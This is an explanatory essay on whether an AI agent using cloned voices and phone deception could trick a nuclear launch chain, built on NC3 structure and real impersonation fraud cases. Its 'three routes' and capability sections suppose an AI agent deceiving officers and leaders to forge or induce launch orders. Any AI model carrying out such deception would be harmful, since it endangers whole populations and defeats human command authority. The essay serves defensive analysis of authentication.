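# Could an AI agent deceive a military launch chain? Voice cloning, phone deception and the authentication of orders

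## What is a launch chain, and what would deceiving one mean?

A launch chain is the set of people and systems through which a decision to use a weapon becomes an order and reaches the forces that carry it out. A nuclear launch chain has to work within minutes, over great distances and possibly under attack. The people who carry out the order usually never meet the leader who gave it, so they have to judge it by what reaches them over a line or on a screen. Software can now imitate a person's voice from recordings, and AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can use tools, including telephone calls) can speak in that voice. Could such an agent cause a launch by deceiving the people in the chain?

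The American chain is the best documented. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe NC3 as the people, equipment and systems that let the President make informed and executable nuclear decisions. It is a patchwork of over 250 components that the armed services added over decades. Cortino and Murphy list AI-enabled deception among the threats it must withstand, along with cyberattacks, attacks on satellites and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the defence authorisation act for 2025 included a policy statement that the use of AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities". This statement covers AI that the United States itself installs, so it does not restrain an outsider who attempts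 deception by telephone.

### The five stages

Countries and weapons differ, but a launch chain generally runs through five stages.

1. **Warning.** Sensors and intelligence services report that an attack is under way or close. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes a preference for two independent sources that rest on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Staff also confirm what their displays show by talking to the sensor sites.
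2. **Consultation.** Officers assess the warning and bring in more senior people, up to the leader and the leader's advisers.
3. **Decision.** Whoever holds the authority decides whether to use weapons, and which ones. In the United States that is the President alone.
4. **Transmission.** A command centre turns the decision into a formal message, with proof of its origin, and sends it to the forces.
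5. **Execution.** Crews check the message and, if it passes, operate the weapons. A two-person rule commonly applies here: two authorised people must act together before a critical step can happen.

The nuclear specialist John Harvey lists the functions of the US system in much the same order and adds one more, keeping control of the surviving forces after the launch.

A launch chain can start with a warning of attack or with the president. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) borrows a distinction from the political scientist Peter Feaver between cases in which the military wakes the president and cases in which the president wakes the military. When the military reports incoming missiles, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. When the president calls unprompted, there is no such deadline and officers can ask questions. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic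 Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would have begun by asking his own operations centre why the president was waking him about nuclear weapons. An impostor who gave a sudden order on a quiet day would prompt the same question. In a crisis, the order would seem less strange and people would have less time to question it.

### Who is speaking, may they order this, and has anyone changed it?

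Checking whether an order is real involves three questions: whether the sender is who he or she claims to be (identity), whether that person may give the order (authority), and whether the message arrived unchanged (integrity).

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps to distinguish authentication, integrity and authorisation. In one of its definitions, authentication protects a communications system against accepting a fraudulent transmission by establishing that the message or its originator is valid. One standard in the glossary treats integrity separately, because people commonly use "authentication" only for checks on a person or source. NIST defines authorisation as a right or permission that someone grants. These definitions come from computer security, but the distinction applies fairly well to orders.

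Proving a caller's identity does not prove that the caller has the authority to give an order, or that the order arrived unaltered. A former president who telephones a command centre the day after a successor takes office has a genuine voice and identity but no authority. A serving general who can prove his identity still lacks the authority to order a strike that only a president may order. If a sitting president gives an order and someone alters the target on the way, the message is false even though the president's identity and authority are genuine.

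In the American case, identity and authority are closely linked because the authority belongs to the office of president. According to Knight-Boyle, the code on the president's card only confirms that the speaker is the president and cannot launch anything, contrary to the popular belief that the president carries "the nuclear codes". Officers must still judge whether an order is legal, because they have a duty to refuse illegal orders and no code can establish legality.

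A cloned voice can directly deceive a listener only about the caller's identity, and only if the listener identifies callers by ear. It does not give the caller authority or affect any integrity check on the message. But a listener who recognises the voice may assume that the caller has authority and that the message is unaltered.

### Always and never

Nuclear command must meet two competing demands. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, whatever the conditions, and must never work by accident or through an unauthorised act. Cortino and Murphy call this the "always/never" requirement. Giles David Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, treats it as a fundamental problem for nuclear command systems in general.

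Adding checks makes a false order less likely to succeed, but each check can also wrongly reject a true order. Suppose an order must pass five independent checks, each of which wrongly accepts one false order in ten and wrongly rejects one true order in a hundred. A false order would pass all five about once in 100,000 attempts, but about one true order in twenty would fail. A bank could accept that failure rate because the customer can try again tomorrow, but a state that relies on certain retaliation to deter an attack could not. Checks also take time, and repeating a failed attempt takes more.

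The calculation works only if the checks are independent. If five officers each decide by whether the caller sounds like the commander, they amount to one check, and a good enough voice clone gets past all five. Warning staff want both radar and infrared for the same reason, because a fault that affects one kind of sensor is unlikely to affect the other.

Genuine orders can run into trouble for ordinary reasons. Knight-Boyle recounts that after the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff removed the president's clothes and his identification card with them, and the FBI later recovered the card from a hospital bin. If authentication had depended on that card alone, a safeguard against impostors would have blocked the president's own orders.

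Both kinds of error are grave. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2019), a think tank in Washington, describes how a president could fail to respond to a real attack because of uncertainty, or launch in response to an attack that isn't real. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so discovering later that the order was a mistake or a fraud would not stop it.

Pre-delegation, in which a president gives commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, is a case of "always" taking priority over "never". Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, report that up to seven senior US commanders held such authority at various times between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The public does not know whether any of it survives. Pre-delegation was meant to keep retaliation possible if an attack killed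 the president or cut communications with Washington. But a commander who can act without Washington must hold everything that a legitimate order needs, so Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander must also be able to make an unauthorised use look authorised to everyone further down the chain.

The balance is partly a policy choice. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that the United States could reasonably wait many hours before responding to a surprise nuclear attack, and should put more weight on control and on avoiding ill-informed use. He also notes the old worry that an attack might cripple the command network and leave a late response much weaker. Davis offers his proposals as candidates for study and does not fully analyze them. If the United States can wait that long, though, the recipient of an order would have time for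 much more checking than a ten-minute timetable allows, which would make an impostor easier to catch.

### The terms of telephone deception

Social engineering is deceiving people into giving access or information, or into taking an action, without breaking the technology. Older definitions in NIST's *social engineering* glossary entry cover only tricking someone into revealing information, with a password as the usual example. The international standard that appears in the *social engineering* entry from SNIA, a data-storage industry association, also covers manipulating people into performing actions. The wider sense is the useful one for a launch chain, because an officer who reveals nothing but does what the caller wants has still been deceived.

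Vishing, from "voice" and "phishing", is social engineering by telephone or other voice call. Caller ID spoofing makes the recipient's telephone display a false number, perhaps that of a colleague or a government office, so a familiar number proves little about where the call began. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to produce speech that sounds like them. The three often go together, but a vishing call needs neither a spoofed number nor a cloned voice, and human con artists relied for decades on a confident manner and a plausible story.

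Cloned speech comes in two main forms. In speech generated from text, software reads written words aloud in the target's voice. A language model can write those words during the call, so no human speaker is needed and one operator can run many calls. The weak points are delay and delivery, because each reply has to come quickly and with the right hesitation or irritation. In live conversion, a person speaks and software changes the sound of their voice to the target's. This keeps much of the speaker's timing and emotion, so the conversation sounds more natural, but every call ordinarily needs a human impostor who knows what the target would say. An AI agent that makes its own calls therefore relies on generated speech, produced either from written text or, in some newer systems, directly as sound. Neither form supplies the real person's knowledge.

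### Three routes to a launch

An impostor could **forge an order** by sending a false call or message that the forces accept as coming from a legitimate commander. This would deceive the people who transmit and carry out orders. The obstacle is the authenticator, a secret value that accompanies or answers a message and shows that its sender holds the right key or code. Even a perfect imitation of the president's voice would not supply that value.

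An impostor could instead **persuade a genuine holder of codes or authority to help**, either by handing over a secret or by using it on the impostor's behalf. Later steps in the chain may then look proper, because both the code and the officer sending it are real. The commanders whom Feaver and Geers describe are the extreme example, since each had the means to produce a convincing order alone. Most people in a launch chain have far less access than that, and the two-person rule exists partly so that persuading one of them is not enough.

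A deceiver could also use false information to **mislead a leader into giving a genuine order**. Authentication would not stop that order, because the right person gave it, with full authority, and it arrived unaltered. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that adversaries could use deepfakes, meaning synthetic audio or video of real people, to fabricate statements by political or military leaders during a crisis. Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, describes a launch decision as the end of a long process with many inputs, which gives a deceiver many possible targets. Davis, who does not mention deepfakes, argues that an authorised decision also needs to be legitimate, rational and well informed, and that most of the work on NC3 has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides.

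### What would "sufficiently capable" mean?

People who say that a sufficiently capable AI could do this may have different abilities in mind. One is better persuasion, which means finding the argument, tone or moment that moves a particular person. Persuasion matters most for winning over an insider or misleading a leader, who has to be convinced. It matters much less against a crew whose task is to compare one value with another.

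Better voice cloning is a narrower improvement. It helps deceive anyone who identifies callers by voice, but once a clone is good enough to pass on a telephone line, improving it further makes almost no difference.

Persistence and scale may matter more than either. An agent can make thousands of calls, keep notes on every answer and build a relationship over months, without getting bored or being paid. A success rate of one call in a thousand is good for a fraudster who can ring anybody, but poor against a small group of trained people who report strange calls to each other, because the failed calls put the rest on guard.

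The remaining ability is obtaining secrets, either by deceiving the people who hold them or by breaking into the systems that store them. This is the ability that would change a forged order's chance of success. It is also the furthest from "talking its way in", because an agent that already held a valid authenticator might not need to imitate anyone's voice.

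## How have cloned voices and automated calls been used in fraud?

Most telephone fraud doesn't require stealing secret information, because the victim can already do what the caller wants. A parent can withdraw cash, and an accountant can send a wire transfer. The impostor only has to make the request seem genuine until the victim acts. A cloned voice helps, though in some of the best-known cases it was a small part of the deception.

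### A call to a parent

In June 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, described one such call to a US Senate subcommittee. She answered a call from an unknown number and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing and asking for help. A man came on the line, said he had the girl and demanded $1 million, later lowering the demand to $50,000 in cash. He threatened to harm the daughter if DeStefano called anyone.

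DeStefano couldn't reach her daughter separately while she was on the line, and the threat discouraged her from trying. Another parent nearby rang the emergency services, where the operator recognised a familiar kind of fraud. The parents also reached DeStefano's husband, who found the girl safe, and DeStefano paid no money.

This kind of call needs only a few tearful words from the cloned "daughter", because a human criminal does the rest of the talking. It is also hard to prove afterwards that software made the voice. In this case, the claim that it did is based on the frightened mother recognizing the voice and on the general pattern of the fraud, not on a published analysis of a recording.

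### Calls to finance staff

Losses are larger when the target controls a company's money. In early 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) recounts that the employee then joined a video call that appeared to include the chief financial officer and several colleagues. After the call, the employee transferred over $25 million to the fraudsters' accounts.

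Hong Kong police said that the fraudsters had prepared the imitations in advance from existing footage, and that the figures on screen gave instructions with little real conversation. The employee discovered the deception only after contacting head office. The employee had earlier had doubts and, in a sense, checked them on the video call, but the fraudsters had arranged that call, so it confirmed nothing. The missing safeguard was an out-of-band check, which means confirming a request over a separate channel that the recipient chooses. A second approver who had not been on the call might also have stopped the payments.

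In July 2024, someone tried to defraud Ferrari by impersonating its chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that an executive received WhatsApp messages, apparently from Vigna, about a confidential acquisition. A caller then gave a good imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent and asked for help with a currency-hedging transaction. The caller said the need for discretion was why the call didn't come from Vigna's usual number.

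No formal procedure stopped the caller from getting this far. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The voice was nearly good enough, but the impostor didn't know something that only Vigna would know. The question was an improvised version of the code words that some families and firms now agree on in advance. It depended on the executive being suspicious enough to ask and confident enough to quiz the boss.

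The largest case of this kind to reach a US court became public in November 2026. Federal prosecutors in New York charged three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. Sheetrit's lawyers have denied that he had any part in it, and no court has yet tried the charges. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* sets out the method that the indictment describes:

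1. The group identified accounting employees who could approve large transfers.
2. An employee received a message through an electronic signature service, apparently from the chief executive, about a confidential deal such as an acquisition. It asked the employee to sign a nondisclosure agreement.
3. A telephone or video call followed, in which AI reproduced the chief executive's voice and sometimes the executive's image.
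4. The "chief executive" referred the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm. This was another impostor, who generally used the name of a real lawyer at one of the firm's European offices.
5. The "lawyer" stressed secrecy and told the employee where to send the money.

The first impostor had supplied the lawyer, so the two voices amounted to a single source, as did the faces on the Hong Kong video call. To the employee, the lawyer looked like an independent source, and a search for the name would have turned up a genuine lawyer. Nondisclosure agreements are common in business, but this one made asking a colleague for advice seem like breaking a promise. Help Net Security reports that Soall kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", with lines meant to keep victims from discussing the calls with colleagues.

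At the companies that lost money, the employee's approval was evidently enough, or nearly enough, to send it. In October 2024 an employee of a New York investment bank believed the impostors' voice, story and lawyer, and authorised a payment of about $2.85 million. The payment also had to pass the bank's back office, which had not heard from the impostors and stopped it before the money left.

The success rate was probably low, though this hardly matters to a fraudster. Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies, according to *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Korea Times. The six thefts listed in the indictment range from $2.7 million to $11.6 million and total about $32 million. If the others were of similar size, about two dozen attempts succeeded. That is a rough guess, since prosecutors may have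 listed the larger thefts, but even a hundred successes would mean that the great majority of companies did not pay.

*Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports that in February 2026 fraudsters cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner, and a private bank then transferred $108 million.

None of these accounts describes an AI agent running the fraud. People chose the targets, wrote the script and, in the New York case, allegedly played the lawyers. AI supplied the chief executive's voice and face. Automation has gone furthest in high-volume fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes investment fraudsters who use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, a different one for each prospective victim. Experiments are better evidence than crime reports of whether software can handle a whole deceptive call by itself.

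### A borrowed badge

A cloned voice can also help a caller pose as a public official. Cole reported that in October 2026 somebody left a voicemail for a resident of Osceola County, Florida, in the cloned voice of Steve Moser of the county sheriff's office, and also used his picture. In this common type of fraud, the caller claims that the victim has missed jury duty or faces an arrest warrant. Moser's rank is unclear. Cole calls him the sheriff, but she quotes Sheriff Chris Blackmon about the case, and the URL of the local news report she links to refers to a captain.

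A parent knows a daughter's voice, and an accountant may know the chief executive's, but most residents of a county have never spoken to a senior officer at the sheriff's office. A clone of that officer's voice would therefore help mainly against someone who compared the message with a video of him. Otherwise, the calls rely on police authority and the fear of arrest, which any confident stranger can exploit. Cole notes that recent reports of similar calls in Georgia and Pennsylvania don't explicitly mention cloning, though they say the callers sometimes sound like local officers.

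An impostor who leaves a voicemail also avoids having to answer questions. The resident could still have checked the message by calling the sheriff's office on its published number.

### What does the FBI's $893 million count?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that it labelled as AI-related. They reported losses of $893.3 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to IC3 that year. Most of the money was lost to investment fraud, though news coverage often links the figure to voice cloning.

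| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $2.13 billion |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million |
| Impersonation of government | 260 | $7.1 million | $798 million |
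| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20.88 billion |

The FBI gives no total for losses involving cloned voices, and its $893 million total for AI-related losses is a poor estimate of them. The closest figure is for "distress" scams, the category that includes DeStefano's call. Victims of these scams claimed losses of over $5 million, well under 1% of the AI-related total. Other categories also include voice fraud. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a business into sending money by hijacking or imitating its communications, includes payment requests in cloned voices as well as emails written by chatbots. Some investment frauds use artificial voices of celebrities or chief executives.

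The "AI-related" label is loose because it covers any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence. It would include a complaint from a victim who put money into a fictitious "AI trading" product, even if the fraudster used no AI, or from one who mistook a human mimic for a voice clone.

Undercounting may be the larger error. Victims who never realise that a voice was artificial have no reason to mention AI when they report the fraud. The FBI makes this point about investment fraud, where reported losses overall exceeded $8 billion, but that total is weaker evidence of undercounting than the FBI suggests, because much of the fraud may have involved no AI. Some victims report to the local police instead of the FBI, or to nobody. DeStefano told the senators that the police had treated her call as a prank. Even if reported, a call in which the victim lost no money would not add to the total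 losses.

The corporate figures look especially incomplete. The FBI counted about $30 million in losses from business email compromise involving AI for all of 2025, while prosecutors attribute $129 million to one group over some 20 months. The periods differ and some of the group's victims were outside the United States, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that large corporate losses often aren't reported to the complaint centre or aren't labelled as involving AI. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime also leaves out roughly 8,900 AI-related complaints and $95 million in losses. The types it lists add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million.

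The figures also don't show a trend. The report's three-year tables for people over 60 have no AI entry for 2023 or 2024, because the FBI did not record the label in those years. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, cited by Help Net Security, 41% of corporate security chiefs said their organisation had faced at least one deepfake incident in an employee's audio call in the previous 12 months. That figure presumably includes failed attempts, and security chiefs may not always know whether a voice was artificial.

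Financial losses don't capture all the harm. The FBI describes impostors who use altered voices in online job interviews, and says their aim generally seems to be access to private computer networks. An impostor hired this way may cause no recorded financial loss. For a launch chain, this access would matter more than a stolen payment.

### Calls to help desks

Impostors also call company help desks to get into employees' accounts. A well-protected account requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone. Employees forget passwords and lose phones, so companies need a procedure for people who can't pass the normal check. An impostor who claims to be one of those people can bypass that check.

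In April 2024, the US health department's cybersecurity centre warned hospitals about callers who posed as employees, often from the finance department, and gave correct personal details. The callers said their phone was broken and persuaded the help desk to register a new one for two-factor authentication. They then redirected payments to accounts they controlled. The alert mentioned voice cloning as a possible aid, but the method doesn't need it, since help-desk staff at a large organisation rarely know an employee's voice.

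In July 2025, the FBI and its American and foreign partners issued an advisory on Scattered Spider, a loose criminal group known for this technique. According to the advisory, members posed as employees to get help-desk staff to reset passwords and move the second proof of identity to a device the group controlled.

Caesars Entertainment, a casino operator, told US regulators in September 2023 that intruders had copied its loyalty-programme database after a social engineering attack on an outsourced IT support vendor. The chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that attackers had got into the company's systems that spring through impersonation involving a third party.

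Clorox, which makes cleaning products, sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, in California in July 2025. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a help-desk worker gave a caller a password without checking who was calling, and that the resulting attack cost Clorox about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. If Clorox's account is right, the worker skipped the company's rule for verifying callers, and a more convincing voice would have made no difference.

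Criminals also deceive banks and telephone companies. According to *Indictment USA v. Habeeb Audu Alade Kazeem Sodiq et al*, participants in one scheme called US banks thousands of times, posing as account holders, giving names and dates of birth, and using a caller ID spoofing service. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a mobile provider to move the victim's number to another phone, so that the criminal receives security codes sent to that number. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million, and only 14 of the complaints mentioned AI.

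A recovery procedure has to accept weaker evidence because it exists for people who have lost the stronger kind. A company can tighten the procedure by requiring a manager's confirmation or a visit in person, but then genuine employees wait longer to get back to work. This is a small-scale version of the "always/never" problem. A president or a military officer can also lose a card or a device, so the procedure that covers that loss deserves as much scrutiny as the normal check.

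### Urgency, authority, secrecy and a person who can act alone

The successful frauds don't all work in the same way, but four conditions recur.

Urgency gives the victim less time to check. It was strongest in DeStefano's call, where any delay seemed to endanger her daughter. The executive impersonations relied on it less. The New York scheme involved a nondisclosure agreement, calls and a lawyer, which gave employees several chances to stop and think, but some still paid.

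Secrecy mattered more there because it cut the employee off from the colleagues most likely to spot the fraud and provided an excuse for oddities such as an unfamiliar number or an unusual payment. DeStefano's caller tried to impose secrecy with threats but failed because other people were within earshot. The Hong Kong fraud ended as soon as the employee spoke to head office.

Authority makes a request seem proper and makes questioning it feel disrespectful. Some callers claim the authority of a chief executive or a sheriff, and the lawyer in the New York scheme added a professional's authority to an executive's. Authority isn't essential, though. In the help-desk calls, the caller posed as an ordinary employee in difficulty and relied on the help-desk agent, whose job is to help, wanting to do so.

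The fourth condition, one person who can act alone, seems to matter most. Urgency, secrecy and authority all influence the person who takes the call. They fully convinced the employee at the New York investment bank, but the bank lost nothing. A second person protects the organisation only if they judge the request separately. If the back office had just asked the employee whether the payment was genuine, the employee would have said yes, believing it was.

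Genuine military orders are often urgent and secret, and they always carry authority. Staff in a launch chain therefore can't treat those features as signs of fraud, as bank employees can be trained to do. The fourth condition is the one that a launch chain can be designed to remove, and the two-person rule removes it when the order is carried out.

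## Have false voices deceived governments or armed forces?

Impostors have reached senators, foreign ministers and the president of a nuclear-armed state, and in wartime they have given orders to enemy pilots in the air. They did so despite the secure lines, official switchboards and call screening that should make governments and armed forces harder to fool than a finance department. Failed attempts are probably overrepresented among the known cases, because deceptions that nobody notices don't make the news. Officials also tend to say little about what they did before they became suspicious.

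### The false Rubio and the false Wiles

In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with a display name that looked like the official email address of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. According to a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent one a text message inviting them to talk on Signal. The impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts, according to the cable as reported by Reuters in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*.

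Signal users choose their own display names, so the name didn't prove the impostor's identity. Recipients could have checked by calling the State Department, but it isn't public whether any of them did, or how the impostor was discovered. The department warned all its embassies and consulates in a cable dated 3 July, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune (2025). One official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

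A few weeks earlier, in May 2025, The Wall Street Journal had reported a similar campaign, in which senators, governors and business leaders got texts and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Some of them heard a voice that sounded like hers, though the calls did not come from her number, according to AM 920 The Answer's *US government is investigating messages impersonating Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles*. Wiles said somebody had hacked the contacts on her personal phone. Those contacts may have helped the impostor more than the voice did, because they included the private numbers of people who had reason to expect a message from her.

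Several of the texted requests at first seemed official to the people who got them, according to the Journal's account, relayed in Fox News' *FBI investigating efforts to impersonate WH Chief of Staff Susie Wiles*. One asked a legislator for a list of people the president might pardon. Recipients grew suspicious when the impostor asked questions about Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer herself, according to The Daily Wire's *FBI Investigating Attempt To Impersonate Trump Chief Of Staff*. The man who imitated Ferrari's chief executive also had a good voice but knew too little. The published reports don't describe anyone handing over money or secrets. FBI officials told the White House that they did not suspect a foreign state, according to Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles*, and they were still trying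 to work out what the impostor wanted.

The official response concentrated on phone security. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that FBI agents briefed congressional staff on securing their devices, and that Senator Ron Wyden criticized the bureau for not recommending stronger protections that most phones already include. Those protections make it harder to steal a contacts list, but they do much less to protect a senator from a caller who uses an unfamiliar number and imitates a familiar voice.

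In August 2026 a British official disclosed that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had exchanged a few short texts with someone he took to be Wiles. The official told The New York Times that the messages had no significance, and that Burnham soon grew suspicious and reported them (*British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump's chief of staff*, 2026). The impostor got into a conversation with the head of government of a nuclear-armed state using only text messages, and Burnham's own judgement apparently ended it.

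### A false defence minister collects a ransom

The officials in those cases seem to have given away little. An Italian businessman did worse in early 2025, when callers posing as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff rang some of Italy's richest people. Euronews (2025) lists the fashion designer Giorgio Armani, Patrizio Bertelli of Prada and members of the Beretta and Menarini families among the targets. The callers asked for around €1 million, supposedly to free Italian journalists kidnapped in the Middle East.

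Massimo Moratti, an oilman and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, made two transfers totalling about €1 million, believing that the Bank of Italy would reimburse him, according to a summary of The Guardian's reporting in the AI Incident Database. The summary also says the fraudsters used a clone of Crosetto's voice in at least one call. Moratti was the only one who paid among the three targets whose complaints appear in ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025).

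Moratti could have rung the defence ministry to check, but the story discouraged him from doing so. Governments that pay ransoms rarely admit it, which made a quiet request to a wealthy patriot more plausible. The fraud was exposed when other businessmen contacted Crosetto. He said that one, a friend, rang to ask why the minister's office wanted his number, and that another said he had already sent money. Crosetto then went public. ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) reports that investigators later found nearly €1 million from Moratti in a Dutch bank account, froze it, and placed two foreign citizens under investigation.

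The fraudsters cloned the voice of a man with authority over Italy's armed forces, but they used it to call people outside the military. Moratti was spending his own money and needed nobody's approval. An Italian officer who took the same call could have checked with a superior or rung an official number.

### Video calls with false ministers

In September 2024 Ben Cardin, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received an email that appeared to come from Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin agreed to a Zoom call. The man on screen looked and sounded like Kuleba, according to The Washington Post's *Senator Lured Into Deepfake Call With 'Malign Actor' Posing as Ukrainian* (2024).

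The man posing as Kuleba aroused suspicion with his questions. He asked whether Senator Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russian territory, adding "I need to know your answer", and tried to get him to comment on a political candidate. Cardin and his staff ended the call and contacted the State Department, which confirmed that the man wasn't Kuleba. Dark Reading's *Elaborate Deepfake Operation Takes a Meeting With US Senator* quotes the notice that the Senate's security office sent out after the call. The FBI opened an investigation, according to Punchbowl News.

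The impostor got his meeting, though the public accounts don't show that he got a useful answer. The call to the State Department was a proper out-of-band check, but it came after the conversation. If Cardin's office had called when the email arrived, the meeting would not have happened. The impostor also helped to expose himself by pressing so hard. A more patient one could have kept a short first call friendly and arranged to speak again.

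Similar calls have deceived British foreign secretaries, at least once before voice cloning was common. In 2018, according to the New York Times, Boris Johnson spent 18 minutes on the telephone with a man who claimed to be the prime minister of Armenia. They discussed Vladimir Putin and the poisoning of the Russian double agent Sergei Skripal, and a recording later became public. Armenia's real prime minister had only just taken office, so Johnson could hardly have known his voice. He was relying on whoever had put the call through, as most ministers do when they first speak to a foreign counterpart. In 2024 David Cameron had a video call and exchanged several texts with someone posing as Petro Poroshenko, a former president of Ukraine.

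### British voices on German frequencies

Armed forces were impersonating each other by voice long before software could help. In 1943 German night-fighter pilots found British bombers with the help of controllers on the ground, who spoke to them by radio. In Operation Corona the Royal Air Force put its own German speakers on the same frequencies. Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret* explains how it worked:

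1. During a raid, listeners at an RAF station called Kingsdown waited for a German controller to come on the air and noted the frequency.
2. They passed the frequency to the radio station at Rugby, which had to tune a transmitter to it quickly.
3. A false controller then spoke to the pilots. Rugby and a second station at Leafield transmitted with enough power to sound like the pilots' own side.

Many of the speakers were German Jews who had fled to Britain and spoke German without a foreign accent. They told pilots to land at once, patrol somewhere else or follow a wrong course, according to SMU's *Operation Corona*.

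The RAF first used Corona against Kassel on the night of 22 October 1943. The raid killed more than 5,000 people and destroyed 61% of the city's buildings. Phillips (2023) writes in *Eighty years ago this week Britain's Aspidistra transmitter attacks German morale* that the false instructions disrupted the German fighter defences. It's hard to say by how much, because the RAF was also using other deceptions that night. It still lost 43 of the 569 bombers it sent, according to Middlebrook and Everitt's *The Bomber Command War Diaries*.

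The Germans noticed quickly, because pilots were hearing two controllers who contradicted each other. In an often-repeated story from that first night, which may have been embellished, the real controller lost his temper and swore. The false one told the pilots that the Englishman was now swearing, and the real one shouted back that he was the one swearing, not the Englishman. Since each controller could denounce the other, the pilots had little except the sound of the voices to tell them which was real.

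The Luftwaffe responded by replacing its male controllers with women. The British then put German-speaking members of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force on the air, according to Secret WW2. The switch to women served as a voice check, but it worked only until the British found women who spoke fluent German. Voice cloning would make it much easier to imitate the new controllers today.

The Germans did not demand a code word with every instruction because this would have been impractical. A code word has to change often, since anyone listening on the frequency hears it too, and checking one takes time that a pilot chasing bombers doesn't have. A pilot who questioned each genuine instruction would have missed the bombers even if the British had not interfered. This is the "always/never" problem again, and the Germans had good reason to favour "always".

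Corona is the strongest precedent for false voices inside a chain of military orders. Pilots whose job was to obey a controller's voice heard an impostor's instead, and by these accounts some of them obeyed it. But a controller's instructions were unlike nuclear launch orders. They were routine, and pilots received many of them in a night, could reverse most of them by turning round, and expected to hear them in ordinary speech.

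The operation also did damage without persuading anybody. A pilot who suspected that one of the voices was British still had to work out which one, and the bombers flew on while he did. Even an impostor with no chance of being obeyed may be able to make people doubt genuine orders.

### A threat to Pakistan's president

On 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began their attack on Mumbai, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a phone call from a man who said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. The caller threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against those responsible. Zardari put the air force on high alert, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). A diplomat who knew about the exchanges confirmed the story to Reuters, which reported that the air force stayed on its highest alert for the next 24 hours. Pakistani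 officials said the air force also scrambled fighters.

The hoax came to light because Pakistan asked Western governments to restrain India. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* describes how Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, rang Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had called Zardari, which he had not done. In effect, the US performed an out-of-band check for Pakistan by contacting the supposed caller on its own line, but only after Pakistan's air force was on alert.

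Pakistan and India disagreed about whether anyone in Islamabad had verified the call before Zardari took it. Sherry Rehman, Pakistan's information minister, said the call came from a verified official number at the Indian foreign ministry. A press report that Blattman quotes on his blog says Zardari took the call apparently without the usual verification. Both accounts could be true if the caller spoofed his number and someone accepted the displayed number as proof of who was calling.

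According to Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story, the hoaxer also tried to reach Rice, still posing as Mukherjee, but checks by American officials stopped the call. He rang Mukherjee's office too, claiming to be Zardari. In the version that NDTV relays, after some checks the operator told him that the minister couldn't take the call and would get back to him. If Dawn is right, one man tried to deceive three governments by telephone during a crisis, and ordinary office procedure stopped him at two of them.

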